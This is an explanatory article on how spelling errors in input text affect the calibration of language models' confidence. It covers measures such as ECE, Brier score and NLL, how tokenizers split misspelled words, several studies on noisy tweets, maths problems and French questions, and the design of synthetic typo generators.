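# Training language models on synthetic typos to keep their confidence calibrated on noisy text

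## Confidence, calibration and what a typo does to a model's input

Language models that sort messages or answer questions can usually estimate the probability that each answer is right. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the answers are right. Spelling errors in the input can worsen calibration, and one proposed fix is to train the model on text with artificial spelling errors.

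A customer types "I was chraged twice this mnoth" into a company's help form, and a model has to send the message to billing, delivery, technical support or cancellations. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of models that choose among options of this kind, gives "billing, 0.97" as an example of what such a model returns. If the model returns this and the company has set an acceptance threshold of 0.90 (the confidence above which its system acts on an answer without human review), the message goes straight to billing. At 0.75, a clerk would read it first. This arrangement is sensible if answers with a confidence near 0.97 are right about 97% of the time, but the company may well have checked this only on clean text, and two of the six words in this message contain errors.

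Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, describe misspellings as pervasive in online writing and easy for people to read, but language software performs worse on them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four basic kinds of typing error: replacing a character, inserting one, deleting one and swapping two neighbours. "Character noise" covers all four, as well as errors made by scanning software, which may misread "rn" as "m".

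### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Researchers measure it in different ways, which can give different numbers for the same answer.

With a fixed list of options, the model computes a score $z_j$ for each option, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

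The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. The probabilities add up to one whether the message is garbled or clean, and nothing in the formula makes them more even when the text is hard to read.

However, not all products report the largest probability. Brom compared an open model, Laya, with a commercial one, Jev. Jev rescales the top probability so that an even guess counts as zero, which with four options turns 0.70 into 0.60. Laya's "confidence" field measures how concentrated the whole distribution is, and with three or more options it can rank two answers in the opposite order from their top probabilities. The same threshold would therefore accept different messages in the two systems.

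A model that writes its answer as free text produces it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The likelihood of the answer is the product of these probabilities. If "technical support" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.95, its likelihood is 0.855. The likelihoods of the four department names add up to at most one, as Brom notes, and the remainder is spread over every other text the model could have written, including "Billing" with a capital letter. Long answers also get lower likelihoods than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the product by another number below one. Some studies therefore use a per-token average, which is about 0.92 here. Training a model to predict the next token does not by itself require either figure to match how often the answers are right.

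The third way is to ask the model how confident it is. In the format that *ConfTuner* (2025) uses, the model gives its answer and then writes "Confidence: 80%". *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out that this works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. However, models reuse a small number of values, so a threshold can only separate a few large groups of answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the probabilities of the digits to refine the estimate. If the model wrote "95%" but also gave an 8 a good chance of being the first digit, the estimate moves below 95. In one example, the finer scale reached 98% accuracy after rejecting 28.1% of the answers, while the comparison method had to reject 39.7%.

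It is not settled which of these readings is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence did better than probabilities estimated by sampling, and another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It also finds that which reading does best can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. A result about noisy text based on one reading of confidence therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

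### Measuring the match

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. The definition concerns groups of answers. It has nothing to offer on whether this particular customer's message belongs in billing.

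With a finite test set there are rarely many answers at exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure sorts them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model sorts 100 misspelled messages and gets the following invented results.

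| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.11. Average confidence over all 100 answers is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.67, so the model is overconfident by 0.11 on average. This equals the ECE because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin. The last row matters most for a company that accepts everything above 0.8. A mean confidence of 0.94 implies three errors among the 50 accepted messages, but there are ten.

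Now suppose 15 answers in the lowest bin are right instead of 9. Accuracy there is 0.75 against a confidence of 0.50, so the model is underconfident on those messages, and ECE rises to 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.15. Overall accuracy has risen to 0.73, and the difference between average confidence and accuracy has shrunk to 0.05. With all 100 answers in a single bin, ECE would be 0.05, so the result depends on the number of bins. Small bins cause another problem. Five answers at confidence 0.9 can have an accuracy of 0.8 or 1.0 but never 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.1 there. Brom warns that this biases ECE upwards when there are few items per bin.

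ECE also has a blind spot. If 40% of all messages concern billing, a model that answers "billing, 0.40" to every message has an ECE of zero and is useless. For this reason careful studies add scores that use the whole set of probabilities. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j \bigl(p_{ij} - y_{ij}\bigr)^2 \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_{i,\text{true}}$$

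where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of option $j$ for message $i$, $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others, and $p_{i,\text{true}}$ is the probability that the model gave to the true option. Lower is better for both. Say the model gives billing 0.97 and each other department 0.01. If billing is right, the Brier score for this message is 0.001 and the NLL 0.03. If delivery was right, they are 1.92 and 4.61. A more cautious model with 0.70 for billing and 0.10 for each of the others scores 0.12 and 0.36 when right, and 1.32 and 2.30 when wrong.

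Which model does better depends on how often billing is the true answer. If it is true in 70% of such cases, and each other department in 10%, the cautious model has an expected Brier score of 0.48 and an expected NLL of 0.94, against 0.58 and 1.40 for the other model. Both scores are "proper", meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected result. But they reward accuracy as well as calibration. If a model's NLL on noisy text improves after further training, the model may have become better calibrated, or it may just get more answers right. Telling which requires measuring accuracy and ECE as well as NLL.

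A separate measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.1 from all of them leaves it unchanged. Brom measured values from 0.80 to 0.96 for Laya and Jev.

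Typos can damage this ranking too. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked text over several passes, on school mathematics problems. AUROC was 0.666 on clean problems, 0.633 with misspellings that people really make, and 0.575 with artificial character swaps. Accuracy was also far lower with the swaps, at 0.37 compared with 0.765 for the human misspellings, so the lower AUROC reflects how badly the swaps damaged the problems, not just that they were artificial.

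The standard tool for correcting confidence after training is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. It divides every score $z_j$ by one number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the model that gave billing 0.97 and the other departments 0.01 each now gives billing 0.77. The highest score stays the highest, so the model's answer and accuracy do not change. Practitioners choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples held out from training. Temperature scaling reduced one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

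With only two options, using one temperature for all messages does not change AUROC. With more options, it can reorder some answers by confidence, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but the temperature does not depend on which messages contain typos. Guo and colleagues also assume that the fitting examples come from the same distribution as later inputs. That assumption does not hold when a temperature fitted on clean messages is applied to misspelled ones.

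Their paper offers a reason for the high confidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training NLL by raising its confidence in those answers. Their networks kept doing this, and in some cases accuracy improved while the quality of the probabilities got worse. If all the training text was clean, the network learned that confidence only from clean text.

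### How one wrong letter changes the input

Most language models use a subword tokenizer to cut text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *TokSuite*. The tokenizer usually begins by separating the text into rough units such as words. It then divides each unit into pieces from its vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a long list of values learned in training. The rest of the network receives only these vectors, not the letters.

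Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building a tokenizer's vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as single pieces and rare ones remain in fragments. A frequent typo such as "teh" may become a single piece if the tokenizer's builders used enough unedited web text, but most typos are too rare for that. Because each merge applies only to an exact pair of neighbours, swapping two letters can block the merges that would have assembled the familiar word.

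Altıntaş and colleagues show what happens to "doctor" when the last two letters change places.

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (byte-level) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

A human reader can see that "doct" is most of "doctor", but the model's vocabulary lists them as separate entries, each with its own number and learned vector, so any connection between them has to come from training. The fragments of a misspelled word may even suggest unrelated meanings. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), one extra letter turns "young", a single token, into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into the pronoun "you" and "neg", which looks like the beginning of "negative". Byte-level models such as ByT5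 avoid this kind of break because they have no learned vocabulary of word pieces.

Typos probably do damage both by splitting words into unusual tokens and by introducing wrong letters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions are surprisingly robust when correctly spelled text is split unusually, such as "young" into "y" and "oung", so an unusual split alone does not necessarily make a model fail. Wrong letters can also cause errors without an unusual split. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly, though both words exist as whole tokens.

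### How far the token sequence moves

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much noise changes a model's input by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. They corrupted English text either by giving each character a fixed chance of being replaced by a random character or by giving each word the same chance of being deleted. Llama's tokenizer splits "doctro" into three tokens, so changing "doctor", a single token, to "doctro" takes one replacement and two insertions, for a count of 3. Deleting "doctor" altogether gives a count of 1.

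Across five tokenizer families, character substitution moved the token sequence 4 to 10 times as far as dropping words at the same rate. The table gives the distances at a rate of 10%, as a fraction of the length of the clean sequence. (The ratios presumably come from unrounded distances.)

| Tokenizer family | 10% of words dropped | 10% of characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
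| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

At higher rates the ratio falls towards 4.

The difference between a typo and a missing word is much smaller per edit than this tenfold ratio suggests. At the 10% rate, one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7. The rest of the ratio comes from the number of edits, since a sentence has several times as many characters as words. If each character of a five-letter word has a 10% chance of replacement, the word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error. A character rate of 10% therefore produces very dirty text, with far more misspelled words than a word rate of 10%, at which one word in ten contains an error.

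The distribution of errors also matters. Tao and colleagues kept the character rate fixed and grouped the errors into increasingly long runs, so that they fell on fewer words. The token distance dropped from 0.73 per token with single characters to 0.36 with runs of twelve. Two test sets with the same character rate can therefore change a model's input by quite different amounts.

The tokenizer affects how a model responds to typos. Nine sentence-embedding models lost quality at similar rates when words were removed, but their results diverged under character noise, with a spread of 14.2% relative to their average. Among the models that shared the MiniLM tokenizer, the spread was 5.6%. A noise test on one model is therefore a poor guide for a model with a different vocabulary.

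Token distance explains only part of the harm. Tao and colleagues found that at equal token distance, a word edit displaces the model's internal representation of the text about three times more than a character edit. This is plausible, since the meaning of a missing word is lost, while some of the meaning of a misspelled word can be recovered. Their results for text-generating models are consistent with this. At the 10% rate, character noise shifted the next-token probabilities by 0.30 on average and word dropout by 0.17, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Character noise therefore had less than twice the effect of word dropout, although it produces at least six times the token distance in such models.

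The study measures how much the next-token probabilities shift. A shift may raise or lower the top probability, and the top answer may be right or wrong, so these measurements don't show how calibration changes. Finding out how large the gap between confidence and accuracy becomes on noisy text requires separate measurements.

### Two ways to close a gap

The model sorted 67 of the 100 misspelled messages correctly, with an average confidence of 0.78. The company can close the gap between accuracy and confidence by raising accuracy to 0.78, for example by training on noisy text or correcting the spelling first, or by lowering average confidence to 0.67. It will prefer to raise accuracy if possible, because more customers then reach the right department. Lowering confidence doesn't sort any more messages correctly, but it pushes doubtful ones below the threshold, so a clerk sees them.

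Training has to lower confidence selectively, because lowering it on every input can worsen calibration on familiar text. Desai and Durrett (2020) give an example in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, though they changed the test material rather than adding typos. They trained the language model RoBERTa to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. On familiar material its accuracy was 82% and its ECE 1.8%; on a deliberately harder set accuracy fell to 42% and ECE rose to 11.9%. They then trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer at 0.9 instead of 1 and so discourages extreme confidence on all inputs. ECE fell to 2.1% on the harder set but rose to 8.8% on the familiar material. If the help form's model became less confident on every message, it would send many clean, correctly sorted messages to the clerk.

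Raising accuracy may also raise confidence. If training on typos lifts the 67 right answers to 75 and the average confidence from 0.78 to 0.86, the company sends eight more messages to the right place, but the model is exactly as overconfident as before.

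## How far confidence departs from accuracy on noisy text

A company can test whether typos damage its model's calibration before it trains anything. It runs the model on labelled clean messages and a misspelled copy of each, then compares how far accuracy and average confidence fall. On the 100 misspelled messages in the earlier example, accuracy was 0.67 and average confidence was 0.78. Suppose the figures for clean copies of the same messages are 0.85 and 0.87. The typos then lowered accuracy by 18 points but confidence by only 9, so overconfidence grew from 2 points to 11.

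The comparison must include clean text, because some models are badly overconfident even when the spelling is perfect. One model discussed below has an ECE of 24% on both noisy and clean questions, so the noise did not raise its ECE.

Two of the studies below report accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. These two figures still set a limit on it. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out in ECE, so it can never be smaller than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy:

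$$\text{mean confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal if no bin is underconfident.

### Misspelled tweets

Zhang, Yao and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*. They believed that nobody had studied the calibration of text classifiers under noise before. They trained BERT, an early language model, to label tweets with one of six emotions, then added character errors to the 4,000 test tweets at five levels. The last column of the table is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the mean confidence only if every bin was overconfident.

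| Noise level | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.1% | 0.020 | 95% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 0.099 | 93% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 0.220 | 90% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 0.291 | 81% |
| 40% | 37.3% | 0.321 | 69% |
| 50% | 31.2% | 0.301 | 61% |

Confidence falls as noise increases, but it starts falling later than accuracy. The first level of noise lowers accuracy by almost ten points and confidence by less than two. By the last level, accuracy has dropped 62 points and confidence 34. ECE improves slightly between 40% and 50% noise because confidence drops eight points while accuracy drops another six, which narrows the gap between them.

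The noise levels are hard to compare with those of other studies. One tweet in the paper is about "feeling more confident that we will be able to take care of this baby". At 10%, only "feeling" changes, to "beeling". At 30%, all six content words contain errors, while "that", "we" and the other small words are intact. At 40% and 50%, the same six words contain more errors, and "confident" ends up as "clonDdiet". The top three levels therefore misspell the same 6 of this tweet's 16 words, and those 6 carry the emotion. Most people typing in a hurry also don't put capital letters in the middle of words.

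The table therefore shows what happens to an older model when errors destroy most of the useful words in a short text. It is good evidence that confidence can fall less than accuracy does, but it does not reliably show how large the gap is on everyday typos.

### Misspelled maths problems

*DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They chose 30% of the words in each problem, leaving numbers alone, and made one character error in each word. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 59.1%, and ECE rose from 9.7% to 35.8%. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell only from 95.4% to 94.9%.

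The way the study measures confidence may explain much of this. It uses the per-token average probability of the final answer alone, given the reasoning the model has already written. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases the value of the house by 150%. If the reasoning ends with 195,000 − 130,000 = 65,000, the model is almost certain to write 65,000 as its answer. The uncertain step was whether the 150% applies to the purchase price or to the total cost. The model settled that several lines earlier, so the probability of the final tokens doesn't include that uncertainty.

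Five runs on this problem gave four different results, from a loss of $10,000 to a profit of $195,000, although confidence in the first answer was 0.95. That confidence score didn't reflect the disagreement between runs, but typos may not have caused the disagreement. The only misspelled word is the man's name, "Jsh", and the 150% is ambiguous even with perfect spelling.

The paper's other worked example has a similar flaw. Its question contains four typos and involves two dice results, with probabilities of a half and a quarter. The task is to give the percentage by which one is more likely than the other. Three runs answered 25% and two answered 100%, with a confidence of 0.9995 in the first answer. The official answer is 25%, but a half is also 100% more than a quarter.

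A fairer test compares several measures of confidence on the same noisy problems. If the typos had left the model's certainty unchanged, all the measures should show about the same overconfidence. *DisCal* includes such figures for the same model on GSM8K.

| Reading of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer's tokens | 0.358 | 0.577 |
| Confidence stated after the model checks its own answer | 0.316 | 0.613 |
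| Certainty averaged over all output tokens | 0.249 | 0.693 |
| Share of five runs that agree on the answer | 0.141 | 0.812 |
| Spread of five answers after grouping similar ones | 0.368 | 0.571 |

Averaging over the whole output, including the reasoning, reduces the error, and comparing five complete attempts reduces it much further. AUROC also rises, so these measures do more than lower every confidence by the same amount. The last row is an exception, even though it also uses five runs. It groups answers by the similarity of their vector representations, which may put two different numbers in the same group and hide a disagreement.

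Noise also makes the runs disagree more. The study measures disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all five answers match and 0.50 when four match and one differs. On GSM8K, average entropy rose from 0.24 when 10% of words were misspelled to 0.42 when 30% were. The typos evidently disrupt the reasoning, but the probability of the final tokens reflects little of the effect.

This only partly explains the nearly constant confidence. The paper gives no clean-text ECE for the other confidence measures, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 0.141 comes from typos. The agreement method also measures confidence in a different answer, the most common of the five instead of the first, and that answer may be right more often. Stated confidence was almost as poorly calibrated as the token probabilities, so the overconfidence isn't limited to one measure.

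The kind of error made an even larger difference than the reading. The paper breaks down ECE by type of edit, using the probability of the final tokens, for GSM8K and for an easier and a harder set of problems. (It does not name the model for these figures.)

| Type of edit | SVAMP (easy) | GSM8K (medium) | AIME (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.220 |
| Deletion | 0.138 | 0.181 | 0.275 |
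| Insertion | 0.316 | 0.490 | 0.463 |
| Substitution | 0.383 | 0.557 | 0.524 |

The paper's sample sentences suggest why. A swap turns "James" into "Jamse", which most readers would barely notice. The substitutions turn "sprint" into "s9rint" and the word "a" into a closing bracket, and one insertion puts a plus sign before "sprint". The procedure protects the numbers in the original maths problem but can still add new digits and symbols, and a stray 9 or plus sign can look like part of the calculation.

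The main test gave each problem one of the four types of typo at random, and its result of 0.358 is close to the average of the four GSM8K figures, 0.344. Most of the rise in ECE therefore seems to come from insertions and substitutions that include characters few people would type by accident. If the breakdown uses the same model, swaps alone would raise ECE by about five points from the clean figure of 9.7%.

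### French multiple-choice questions

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found hardly any extra miscalibration on noisy text. They took French questions with fixed answer options from seven datasets, covering tasks from rating product reviews to mathematics, and made a lightly and a heavily altered version of each question. The heavy version has all the errors of the light one, plus more.

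The questions fall into three equal groups. In the first, some words lose their apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), and in the second, some lose their accents. In the third, keyboard typos replace one letter of a word with a neighbouring letter on a French keyboard. The typos never change the first letter of a word, a word of fewer than four letters or a number, and they never produce another common French word. The heavy versions alter about 10% of the words, or 5% in the apostrophe group. Three human reviewers checked a random sample to make sure the edits had not changed the right answers.

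Six open Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models answered 3,360 test questions in each version. They picked a lettered option without writing any reasoning, and a model's confidence is the largest softmax probability among the options. The table compares the heavy versions with the originals, with all changes in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in mean confidence | Clean ECE | Change in ECE |
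|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96% | −1.79 | −1.03 | 4.67% | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39% | −1.31 | −1.46 | 6.49% | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65% | −0.68 | −1.41 | 3.77% | +0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41% | −1.34 | −1.10 | 23.95% | +0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86% | −1.16 | −0.81 | 16.41% | +0.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66% | −0.63 | −0.49 | 16.44% | +0.19 |

Confidence fell by roughly as much as accuracy, and in two of the Qwen3 models it fell by more. A rise in ECE need not mean more overconfidence. Qwen3-32B's confidence dropped twice as much as its accuracy, and its ECE went up. The model was probably a little underconfident on clean questions already, because its best-fitting temperature is below 1, which raises confidence. The errors in the text made it more underconfident, and this increased its ECE.

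None of the twelve changes in ECE (six models, each with light and heavy errors) is statistically significant after Yu and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons. The 95% intervals are narrow and none extends above 1.6 points, so for errors of this kind and quantity, the data rule out anything close to the 26-point rise on the maths problems.

The Brier score and NLL got worse for every model at both levels. For Qwen3-8B, NLL rose from 0.654 to 0.681 on the heavy versions. Part of the increase reflects the lost accuracy. The increases on the heavy versions were significant for all three Qwen3 models but none of the Gemma-3 models.

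The average changes are small partly because answers changed in both directions. With heavy errors, 3.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers went from right to wrong and 1.6% went from wrong to right. Most of the answers that went wrong had been close calls. In five of the six models, at least 83% of them came from the quarter of originally right answers with the smallest lead over the second option, while for Gemma-3-4B the figure was 63%. This helps explain the steady ECE. If a few typos mainly overturn answers that already had low confidence, there is little unjustified confidence to remove.

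Overall ECE can still fall while calibration gets worse in one confidence range, as happened with Qwen3-14B. When its confidence was between 0.4 and 0.5, 51% of its answers were right on the original questions and only 34% on the heavily altered ones, although mean confidence was about 46% in both cases. Between 0.8 and 1.0, where a company would usually set its acceptance threshold, the relation between confidence and accuracy hardly changed in any of the models.

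The averages also understate the effect of typing errors because they include missing apostrophes and accents, which did less harm. Heavy keyboard typos alone lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Qwen3-8B lost the most accuracy, and its results differed by task. On product reviews, its accuracy fell by 6 points and its ECE rose from 16.2% to 20.5%. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell by 8 points, but its ECE also fell, from 7.7% to 6.7%. These figures are rough because each is based on 160 questions.

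### Models built for sorting messages

The help form in the example would probably use a decision model, which takes a message and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one pass. Jev, the commercial product that Brom examined, is a decision model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits five open decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Its typo test swaps or replaces characters in 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words but leaves words such as "not" and "never" unchanged, so that a typo cannot reverse the meaning of a sentence.

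This is close to what a company would want to know, but the samples are small, with 300 items per dataset and only 150 for the largest model. Delaunay computes a 95% interval for each change in accuracy and ECE from 1,000 random resamples of the test items. The width of such intervals can be estimated from the French results. If 3.4% of answers go from right to wrong and 1.6% from wrong to right, the change in accuracy has a margin of about 2.5 points either way with 300 items and 3.6 points with 150. Qwen3-8B's 1.8-point loss would be indistinguishable from zero at either size. With the 3,360 French questions, the margin is about 0.75 points.

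The upward bias of ECE in small bins also matters at this size. If 300 answers fall evenly into ten bins and accuracy in each is near 0.8, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.06. An audit with 300 items can detect a collapse like BERT's, but finding no significant change would be weak evidence against moderate damage.

Delaunay leads with an ECE of 0.030 to 0.087 for models of at least 4 billion parameters. These figures come from sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, so they don't measure calibration on text with typos.

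According to the audit, the field labelled "confidence" is not the top probability in the four models below 10 billion parameters, as in Laya. In one medical example, the top option has a probability of 0.896 but the field shows 0.632. A company that compared this field with accuracy on clean and noisy text would find a large underconfidence that isn't there, and might then miss real overconfidence caused by typos.

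### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in the amount of noise, but that cannot fully explain their different results. The French questions have errors in at most about a tenth of their words, and the maths problems in nearly a third. In the BERT experiment, ECE more than doubled between the 10% and 20% noise levels. Yet even at a nominal 10%, BERT lost 9.6 points of accuracy on tweets, more than twice the worst loss from keyboard typos in the French study. The French typos keep the first letter of a word and change only one other, while the noise in the tweets could fall on any letter of the one word that names the emotion. BERT is also a much older model.

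Noise that lowers accuracy by similar amounts can have very different effects on confidence. BERT at the 20% noise level lost 25 points of accuracy and about 5 points of confidence. The DeepSeek model lost 27 points of accuracy and about half a point of confidence. BERT and the French models compute confidence directly from the misspelled text, whereas DeepSeek's confidence is measured after it has written a page of correctly spelled reasoning, so its final tokens depend on text without typos. This is probably the main reason for the difference, given how much better the other readings did on the same problems, though the two experiments also differ in model and task.

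Calibration on noisy text also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested BERT on two more datasets and averaged ECE over five noise levels and four types of noise, three of which mainly replace or rearrange whole words. The average was 0.217 for identifying emotions in tweets, 0.133 for deciding whether a sentence answers a question and 0.083 for sorting news by topic. RoBERTa gave the same order. A news item about football probably contains many words that point to sport, so it can lose several and still be recognizable, while a tweet may have only one word that separates sadness from anger. A help-form message like "I was chraged twice this mnoth" is closer to the tweet because it has few words that indicate its topic. However, there are no clean-text figures for the two additional datasets, so some of the difference between tasks may have existed before the noise was added.

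The BERT and French studies vary the amount of noise but measure confidence in only one way, while *DisCal* compares the ECE of several confidence measures, but only at 30% noise. This makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the noise and how much from the choice of measure. A fairly simple experiment would separate the two. It would give one reasoning model the same problems with 0%, 10% and 30% of words misspelled, using only errors that people really make, and record both the probability of the final tokens and the agreement among several runs. Until someone does this, a company has little reason to expect either the French result or the maths result on its own messages.

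### Larger models

In the French study, larger models lost less accuracy. With heavy errors, the loss shrank from 1.79 to 1.31 to 0.68 points as Qwen3 grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, and from 1.34 to 1.16 to 0.63 points as Gemma-3 grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion. Their probabilities did not become consistently steadier with size. The increase in NLL was 0.027, 0.018 and 0.024 in the Qwen3 models, and it grew with size from 0.007 to 0.018 to 0.024 in the Gemma-3 models. Changes in ECE followed no pattern by size.

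Model family affected calibration far more than model size did. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same accuracy on clean questions, but Gemma's ECE is 16.4% and Qwen's is 6.5%. Choosing Qwen over Gemma would improve calibration more than typos of this kind could worsen it.

On noisy maths problems, larger versions of the DeepSeek model were somewhat less overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) on GSM8K was 0.358 with 7 billion parameters and 0.275 with 14 billion. On AIME it was 0.472, 0.456 and 0.423 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The larger versions may be less overconfident simply because they solve more problems, and *DisCal* reports no figures for them on clean text. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has as many parameters as the largest DeepSeek version but was trained differently, had an ECE of 0.771 on AIME.

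No model in these four studies has more than 32 billion parameters, so the studies don't directly measure the largest commercial systems. The trend in accuracy suggests that such systems lose little accuracy on ordinary typos. The results don't support the same guess about calibration, which did not improve reliably with size between 4 and 32 billion parameters.

Many of these systems also reason before they answer, so the probability of the final tokens may be a poor guide to accuracy, and some providers hide token probabilities. A company would then have to ask the model for its confidence or run each message several times and check whether the answers agree. On the misspelled maths problems, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by nearly as much as the token probabilities did. Agreement among five runs was a much better measure, but it requires generating five answers to every message.

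## Building synthetic noise that resembles real errors

On the misspelled maths problems, substitutions such as "s9rint" gave an ECE almost four times as high as swaps such as "Jamse". The choice of artificial errors therefore matters to a company training on them, because the training could be wasted on mistakes that no customer makes. The five steps in building a noise generator are choosing the kinds of error, setting how often they occur, protecting the content that decides the answer, corrupting the text before the tokenizer splits it, and reading a sample of the results.

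### Choosing the errors

A generator is made up of operators that each make one kind of change. A company's help form might need the following operators if some customers write in French and others send letters that the company scans.

| Operator | Example |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | billing → billinh |
| Deletion | billing → biling |
| Insertion | month → monthj |
| Doubling | refund → reffund |
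| Transposition | month → mnoth |
| Removed accent | facturé → facture |
| Scanning confusion | return → retum |

The simplest generator picks a letter at random and replaces it with any other letter, so "month" may become "moqth". *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduced a more realistic one, MulTypo, which imitates typing on a physical keyboard in 12 languages. MulTypo replaces a letter only with the key directly to its left or right. It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, because swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. Insertions make up 15.25% of its errors, and the other three kinds make up 28.25% each.

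MulTypo never changes the first letter of a word, and it is more likely to change later letters than earlier ones. When "charged" gets a typo, the error falls on the second letter 11% of the time and on the last letter 22% of the time. A word's chance of getting a typo grows with the square root of its length, so "charged" is about 1.5 times as likely as "was" to get one. With a fixed chance per letter, it would be more than twice as likely.

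These rules exclude some plausible errors. MulTypo never swaps letters to turn "charged" into "chraged" or "month" into "mnoth", because the left hand types both "a" and "r" and the right hand types both "n" and "o". It also doesn't model touchscreen typing, where autocorrect changes which errors remain in the text.

Human raters found MulTypo's output more natural than random noise in most languages. Each rater judged 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a version without the keyboard rules. In English, raters called an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. The averages were 9.6 and 6.7 in French, and 6.0 and 6.6 in Arabic, where the difference was not significant. Two thirds of the sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, and raters found these less natural than the ones at 10%.

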